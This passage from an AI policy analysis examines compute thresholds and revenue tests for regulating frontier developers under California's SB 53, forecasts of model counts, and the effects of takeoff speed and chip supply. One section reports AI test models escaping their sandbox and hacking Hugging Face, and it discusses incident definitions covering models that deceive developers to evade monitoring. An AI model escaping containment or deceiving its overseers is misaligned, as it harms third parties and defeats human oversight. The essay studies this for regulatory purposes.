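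The known runs are smaller than the median scenario implied, but spending has kept growing quickly. A regulator should probably still plan for the median counts, because companies could train many more models above 10^26 FLOP with the chips they already have.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A regulator can avoid the growing count by defining the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule for every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. In their median forecast, this rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

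The invented example shows why this number is so stable. When every run became ten times as large, the threshold also rose tenfold, and six models a year were still above it. But this happened because the example assumes that the mix of sizes stays the same. Epoch AI's scenarios vary the number of models this close to the largest run, giving 3, 11 and 56 for 2030. If many companies keep up with the leader, a moving threshold also covers many models.

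The drawback of a moving threshold is that it exempts models it once covered, though they are no less dangerous. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after two years, and the same model falls far below it. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would also be exempt, although it would be more capable than the old one. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so after two years a given amount of compute would achieve what previously took 3 to 28 times as much.

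*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a strategic model in which each increase in compute brings a smaller gain in performance, so the advantage of the largest models over cheap ones shrinks. A moving threshold could then leave out a model that is nearly as good as the leader but used a hundredth of the compute. The paper concludes that governments would have to monitor many more systems or regulate something other than total compute.

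There is a reasonable case for no longer covering old models, because society adapts. Once companies have fixed the software flaws that a certain level of AI can find, another model at that level does less harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that the threshold may have to stay below the frontier if society does not adapt quickly enough. In a takeoff of a few months, society almost certainly would not adapt in time. A moving threshold is easier to defend if takeoff lasts years, though some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, may be slow to fade even then.

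If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP tomorrow, the moving threshold would rise to 10^27 and every other known model would drop out of scope. A rule based on rank would avoid this. For its own statistics, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so one very large run takes only one of the ten places.

Moving thresholds also make planning harder. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, lists unpredictable changes in scope and fears that agencies will gain too much discretion among the main barriers to updating rules. A formula leaves the agency little discretion, but it makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals train, which they may keep secret.

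### From models to developers

A regulator deals with companies, and one company may train many models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three accounted for more than half. The table applies three thresholds to the list. The higher figures include the eight models without estimates, all from OpenAI or Google.

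| Threshold in mid-2025 | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 12 |
| A tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 6 to 14 | 5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 to 10 | 2 to 4 |

The five developers above the moving threshold are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks the same five as the largest frontier developers, with xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. This list is uncertain, however, because the Chinese company Zhipu had a model at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate was inferred from test scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

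The simplest way to convert a forecast of models into a number of developers is to divide by 2.75, the average number of models per developer on the list. Dividing Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2028 this way gives 60 developers above 10^25 FLOP and 29 above 10^26. These figures are probably too high, because the forecasts count every model ever trained above the threshold, and a company that releases several a year adds to the count of models but not of developers.

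It is better to treat the large developers separately. Suppose the five leading developers each train three models a year above 10^26 FLOP from 2026 to 2028, for a total of 45, and each remaining developer trains two over the whole period.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | From the five leaders | From others | Total developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (low end of forecast) | 45 | 0 | 5 |
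| 81 (median) | 45 | 36 | 23 |
| 148 (high end) | 45 | 103 | about 57 |

The forecast's range for models is about threefold, but the range for developers is more than elevenfold. The number of developers also depends heavily on how many models the leaders train. If each leader trained five models a year instead of three, the leaders would account for 75 of the 81 models in the median forecast. The remaining six would come from only three other developers, for a total of eight developers.

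The legal definition of a model also affects these numbers. Under the EU's guidelines, a modified model counts as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most such models come from companies already covered, but a company that heavily modifies someone else's open-weight model would be an additional developer for the regulator to supervise.

### What the forecasts assume about takeoff

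Both forecasts extend recent trends, and Epoch AI does not model faster algorithmic progress, radical changes in how developers use compute, or the effects of regulation. The forecasts therefore describe steady AI progress over years, with time for many companies to build large clusters. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow 1.3-fold during a three-month takeoff starting in January 2027, 3.5-fold over 18 months, and nearly eightfold over three years. A regulator who expects a slow takeoff can use these figures to plan, with wide margins.

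They are of little use for a fast takeoff, because three months leave little time for new companies to obtain chips and train large models. A fast takeoff instead changes how much the leading companies can do with the chips they have. At the speed assumed above, the New Carlisle data centre could perform 10^26 operations about every four days. One company could therefore complete about twenty training runs above the threshold in three months, and a rule that required a separate report on each would produce a lot of paperwork about a single developer.

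These counts include only public models, so they might also miss the most important ones in a fast takeoff. Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may still cover models that a company never releases.

Regulators can also use the expected length of takeoff to decide how far below the largest run to set a moving threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer L months behind the leader in compute has used 1/5^(L/12) as much. If takeoff lasts T months, the threshold has to be no higher than 1/5^(T/12) of the largest run to cover every developer that would enter takeoff before the leader finishes it.

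| Length of takeoff | Highest threshold that covers every developer entering in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% of the largest run |
| 18 months | 9% |
| 36 months | 0.8% |
| 60 months | 0.03% |

Kumar and Manning's threshold of a tenth is therefore roughly right for an 18-month takeoff and much too high for one that lasts three years or more. Even for 18 months, it works only if developers are as far behind in capability as in compute, and those that copy from the leader are closer in capability. On the mid-2025 estimates, no Chinese developer would be above the threshold, but on the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's lag, one would join an 18-month takeoff within its first nine months.

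## Choosing a threshold and a size test for developers

To decide which developers to cover, lawmakers usually combine a compute threshold, which picks out models that may be dangerous, with a size test, which exempts companies too small to bear the duties. Either test can miss a dangerous developer or burden a harmless one, and takeoff speed affects which mistake is worse.

### Whom the laws cover

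The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The presumption has no revenue test, so it applies to a startup with one large model as well as to Google.

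The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a threshold ten times as high, adds a size test, and puts developers in two tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
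| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use |

The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A startup with a model above 10^26 FLOP has to report incidents but doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

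The 10^26 operations include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used that much compute itself or intends to, so the law does not cover a startup that fine-tunes another company's large model. The size test includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot avoid it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

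Most of the duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. A large company with one model above 10^26 FLOP and five below it must publish risk assessments only for the model above the threshold. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models.

According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents by excluding general-purpose models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's proposed power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. An earlier Assembly analysis had described that power as a way to keep the law responsive to new technology. The gaps that appeared in 2026 therefore resulted partly from concessions made to pass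 the bill.

California's choices also matter in other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law with SB 53 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks. It also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

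### Why SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached the open internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these events triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The state held that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

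Developers must report an event only if it involves one of their frontier models and fits the definition of a critical safety incident. The hack may have met neither condition.

McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold left the incident outside the rules. If OpenAI's two models took less compute than that to train, SB 53 encouraged a report but did not require one. The threshold also excludes large models early in training, because a model becomes a frontier model only when its own training compute passes 10^26 FLOP. A run that will end at 3 × 10^26 FLOP is outside the definition for the first third of its compute.

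The second condition would probably have excluded the hack even if both models had used ten times as much compute. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
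- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The hack is not known to have caused any death, injury or billion-dollar loss, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closest, but the models broke into another company's systems, and a model can escape a sandbox through a software flaw without deceiving anybody. OpenAI could also have argued about what the test was designed to provoke. A case for reporting might have been possible, but it would have been hard to make.

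Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have been enough to make the hack reportable. OpenAI addressed the other condition in August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the hack well, but if the law kept its threshold, the same conduct by a model below 10^26 FLOP would still not have to be reported. California needs both changes to make similar incidents reportable.

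California's review focuses mainly on the definition of an incident. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommends broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. Standards that broad would go well beyond the two tiers in SB 53, so the legislature will have to decide again which duties, if any, depend on size.

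### Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI, and that some used considerably less. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Developers usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish accepts that publishing them will reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage.

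According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on that post, guesses that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several versions of the smaller Opus used less. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but many of its widely used models are not frontier models.

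The disclosure also weakens a common argument for a high threshold, that the most capable models will always be the ones trained with the most compute. A law that applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed some Anthropic models that were state of the art at release, though the argument may still hold for the single best model.

### How capable models stay below a threshold

Better algorithms are the simplest reason a compute threshold can stop covering equally capable models. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient. Anthropic could then train an equally good model with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold, and another small improvement would bring the compute needed below it.

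By the same reasoning, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset between 17 months and almost four years of algorithmic progress, because the compute needed takes that long to fall tenfold when progress is 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. That period would shrink to 6 to 16 months if AI tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, and to 2 to 5 months if AI made it ten times as fast. A fast takeoff could therefore cancel out the entire reduction before the takeoff ended.

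Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, describes several other ways the compute count misses what makes a model capable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so a simple total worked. It works less well now that later stages contribute so much.

Reinforcement learning gives more capability per operation than pretraining. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and added reasoning training that likely took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With that training and more computation when answering, scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally. A model trained with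 5 × 10^25 FLOP could make a similar gain while reaching a total of only about 5.5 × 10^25.

This gap may shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning, which adds to a model's total training compute. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than compute for pretraining. But Anthropic's disclosure, which includes reinforcement learning in its totals, shows that most Claude models had still not crossed the threshold in 2026.

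With distillation, much of the compute behind a model goes into training another one. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller student model to imitate it. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the teacher is a frontier model and the student is not, though the student may be the one customers use. If a rival trained the student on the teacher's published answers, the rival might not be a frontier developer. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute.

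Regulators could count more of this hidden compute, but this would not always change which models are covered. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, and an addition of that size would rarely decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. Including the teacher's training compute would have much more effect, raising the student's total in the example above elevenfold, to 3.3 × 10^26. Counting it would also make the law harder to obey, since a developer that imitates a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used to train it.

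Giving a model tools such as web search adds nothing to its training compute, and neither does letting it reason longer at inference. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes an ordinary Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

### Other ways to pick out dangerous models

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are sensible criteria for judging a threshold, and training compute does well on the first two but badly on the third. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

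Testing what models can do is more direct. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy* summarises a report to the state by experts who thought fixed thresholds were both too narrow and too broad. They preferred to consider a model's capabilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves under attack. A small model that helps write malicious software would then face scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses company data might not. But a developer learns the results of such tests only after training, and the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so regulators need some other basis for deciding who must test.

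Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike FLOP, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, because a more efficient developer reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would therefore miss gains like o1's.

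Epoch AI concludes that compute is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It also suggests regulating whole organisations, which avoids many disputes about what to count. If SB 53 covered every general-purpose model of a large frontier developer, one model above 10^26 FLOP would be enough to bring all of that developer's smaller ones under the law. The distilled student in the example would be covered if its developer had also trained the teacher.

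### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish says the company supported 10^26 FLOP in SB 53 as a starting point and now believes that threshold misses capable models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicts that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can afford compliance more easily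 than small ones.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first of these. If several models at or near the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below the compute they used. The hundredfold gap may well be right for the largest runs, but a threshold has to be low enough to cover the most efficient dangerous model as well as the biggest one.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, and at 40 percent of that speed a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. Many startups could raise $14 million, and more will be able to afford such a run as chips get cheaper. Compliance also has fixed costs. If it cost $2 million a year, a startup with $50 million in revenue would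 spend 4 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01 percent.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover "most of Silicon Valley" in the next few years. Only 12 developers were known to have a model above it in mid-2025, and even 60, the rough estimate for the end of 2028, would be a small fraction of the technology industry.

Anthropic's critics also question its motives. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a statement, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares, that accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". McCandlish answers that a lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That is a fair reply to the charge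 that Anthropic wants rules only for others, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because rules that bind everyone can still favour the developers who can best afford to comply.

### Four hypothetical developers

Much of this dispute depends on the size test, as four imaginary companies show.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Compute spending this year | Largest model (FLOP) | Near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
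| A, an established company | $20 billion | $15 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B, an efficient rival | $4 billion | $3 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| C, a new laboratory with no products | $10 million | $1 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| D, a software startup | $50 million | $60 million | 2 × 10^25 | No, two years behind |

A good rule would cover A, B and C and leave out D.

| Rule | Covers | Misses | Burdens needlessly |
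|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | A, C | B | Nobody |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | A | B, C | Nobody |
| 10^25 FLOP | A, B, C, D | Nobody | D |
| 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | A, B | C | Nobody |
| 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue or compute spending | A, B, C | Nobody | Nobody |

Anthropic's claim holds up, because neither rule with the higher threshold covers B. Sacks's claim is true of a bare 10^25 threshold, but adding a revenue test exempts D. He said "eventually", though, and a revenue test exempts a growing company only temporarily. If D doubled its revenue every year, it would pass $500 million in the fourth year, reaching $800 million. A three-month takeoff would be over long before then, but a slow one might still be under way. With $800 million in revenue, D would have a weak case that it was too small to comply.

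C is a hard case for both sides because it has a frontier model and investors' money but hardly any customers. Under a revenue test, it would wrongly count as a small business. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties and no civil penalties. A laboratory that planned to keep its AI for its own research would be in much the same position.

Adding compute spending to the size test would cover C. It works perfectly here partly because the figures for C and D are so far apart. A very efficient laboratory that spent $300 million a year could be as dangerous as C and still not be covered. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included a spending test. It would have covered certain fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at the average market price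 of cloud compute. Using market prices keeps a company that owns its chips from claiming that its runs were cheap.

Any fixed cut-off gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will train to slightly under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay under $500 million. A size test that counts either revenue or spending is harder to evade, because a company would have to keep both low, and a serious contender can hardly avoid spending on chips.

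### Which mistake is worse

In a fast takeoff, missing a dangerous developer is clearly worse, because the legislature has no time to correct the law. The Hugging Face hack happened in late July 2026, and California published its recommendations in November. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on them with the legislature starting in January 2027. California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two thirds of legislators agree to speed them up or the state finds another route (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, about 17 months after the hack, which is more than five times the length of a three-month takeoff.

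In a fast takeoff, the worst model for the rules to miss would be one from a leading company. The leader discovers better algorithms first, so its new models may be the first to have dangerous capabilities despite being trained with less compute than the threshold. Lowering the threshold helps, but covering all of a large developer's models helps more, because efficiency gains then can't take any of them out of scope.

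A size test does little harm in a fast takeoff if it covers C. D is two years behind and cannot catch up in three months, so leaving it out makes almost no difference to safety. But SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A test based on compute spending in the current quarter would cover it sooner.

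Needless coverage matters more in a slow takeoff. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 small developers $2 million a year. Together they would pay $25 million over a three-month takeoff and $500 million over a five-year one. The rule might also drive some of them out of business or discourage others from starting, which would leave more of the market to the largest companies. A slow takeoff also gives legislators time to begin with a size test and add smaller developers when there is evidence that they have become dangerous.

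That evidence could arrive fairly soon. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in two years D could use the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. That model would roughly match today's frontier. A rule that burdens D needlessly at the start of a slow takeoff might therefore be justified by the middle, unless better defences had made today's frontier models harmless by then. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

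A legislator who does not know whether takeoff will be slow or fast should probably set the compute threshold low, use a size test that counts spending as well as revenue, and cover every model of the companies that pass. If takeoff is slow, the legislature can repeal pointless duties, but if it is fast and the law left out B or C, the legislature would not be able to add them before takeoff was over.

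## Reaching compute that is already installed

Companies covered by a compute rule usually have their chips already. Governments can control chips most easily at the point of sale or export, but blocking sales doesn't affect the chips already running in data centres. If takeoff takes only a few months, those chips will be most of the compute available.

### How fast a halt to new chips takes effect

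Suppose new chips make the stock of installed compute grow g-fold a year. Without a rule, the stock would be g^t times its present size after t years. If governments stopped every new chip, it would stay at its present size, so the halt would remove a fraction 1 − 1/g^t of the compute that would otherwise exist.

Epoch AI estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, counting all the major chip designers. Its older estimate of 2.3-fold a year covers only Nvidia's chips. The last column of the table uses the newer rate and assumes that a chip comes into use three months after its sale, so a ban on sales has no effect for the first three months.

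| Time since the halt | Compute removed at 2.3-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth, with a three-month installation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| 6 months | 34% | 45% | 26% |
| 18 months | 71% | 83% | 78% |
| 36 months | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| 5 years | 98% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A delay between sale and installation is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If sales had been banned then, the installed stock would still have grown by 25 to 67 percent as the chips already sold were installed.

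Growth in total compute may also slow. If the compute added each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total will fall towards that rate. At 2.5-fold, an immediate halt to new chips would leave the world with 20 percent less compute after three months than it would otherwise have had, 75 percent less after 18 months and 99 percent less after five years. A rule that stopped only half of new chips could never reduce the total by more than half.

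Even if a halt kept the world's stock of chips from growing, a single company could still expand its compute by renting chips that others already have. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the 16 million working chips at the end of 2025, and its compute had been quadrupling every year. If the world's stock had stopped growing then, OpenAI could have kept up that pace for 13 months before it was using half of the stock. Prices would have risen steeply long before that, but a company in the middle of a takeoff might be able to outbid everyone else.

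### Getting more from the same chips

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this efficiency by how little training compute a given capability takes. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the next year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP will then achieve what takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is its effective compute in today's terms. Some economists use the term slightly differently, to mean the amount of AI research work that a stock of chips can supply, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

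Chips grow 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows about tenfold. If no new chips were added, efficiency gains alone would still increase effective compute 5.2-fold over 18 months. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, efficiency would rise almost 16-fold in three months, while the halt would have reduced the number of chips by only a quarter compared with no halt.

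Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI.

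| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after 18 months on the same chips |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2 times today's |
| 3-fold | 5 times |
| 10-fold | 32 times |
| 16-fold to 60-fold | 64 to 465 times |

MIRI's figure tracks the model that uses the least compute to reach a capability someone may already have reached, so it applies mainly to developers who are catching up. The first three rows are more relevant to a leading developer with a fixed stock of chips.

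Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one, for example through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeatedly improving the same model this way could reduce the need for the largest training runs, which can take three months or more. They expect this approach to work better for AI research, where a program can quickly test whether a change helped, than for biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

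Letting a model reason for longer at run time takes chips, but a company can move them from other work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research compute by turning its customers away, without buying any chips. Losing those customers would ruin an ordinary business, but a company that expected to have vastly better AI in three months might accept the loss. Some proposals therefore limit how a company divides its compute between customers and research.

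Finally, the chips can run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that took up to a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. Running models more efficiently would enlarge this workforce further, again without new chips.

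So far, large numbers of AI agents doing research have accomplished far less than the same number of people would. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept making progress at around $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up.

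### How much compute it takes to find better algorithms

A halt to new chips would be more effective if finding better algorithms required ever more chips. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, investigated this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, both among the best open-weight models of their time. Where each innovation's original paper gave enough detail, Barnett worked out the total operations used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

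Many important ideas took little compute to test. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to test because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some needed many chips at once.

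Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have made under a cap. Capping total operations at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. These estimates may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and abandoned failures sooner.

The study also undercounts compute. It includes only what researchers reported in the original papers, so it misses failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. It omits reinforcement learning and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI keep secret. OpenAI spends billions of dollars on experiments, which would make little sense if eight chips were enough. The study also gives every innovation equal weight, though the transformer probably did more for AI than most of the others combined.

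The compute used for these innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress by then, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI already had enough chips to run about 1,700 experiments of that size at once.

### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop takeoff

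The hardest question is what happens when AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues begin with a model in which experiments never run short. The quality of AI software, A, improves with research effort, E:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the workforce that the same chips can run, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β. Averaging over three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

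Those values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI. Their central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90 percent interval extends well below 1, where progress would slow over time. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and they want companies or researchers to run experiments that would provide better data.

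Epoch AI had earlier raised a more basic objection, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to answer. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Tom Davidson wrote the reply. Epoch AI's objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, so millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Economists would express this with a formula in which K is compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of progress:

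Y = [0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do, so with K fixed at 1, the pace approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ) as labour grows indefinitely.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
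| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Epoch AI's example uses a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4. At that value, no number of AI researchers could speed up progress more than about sixfold, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

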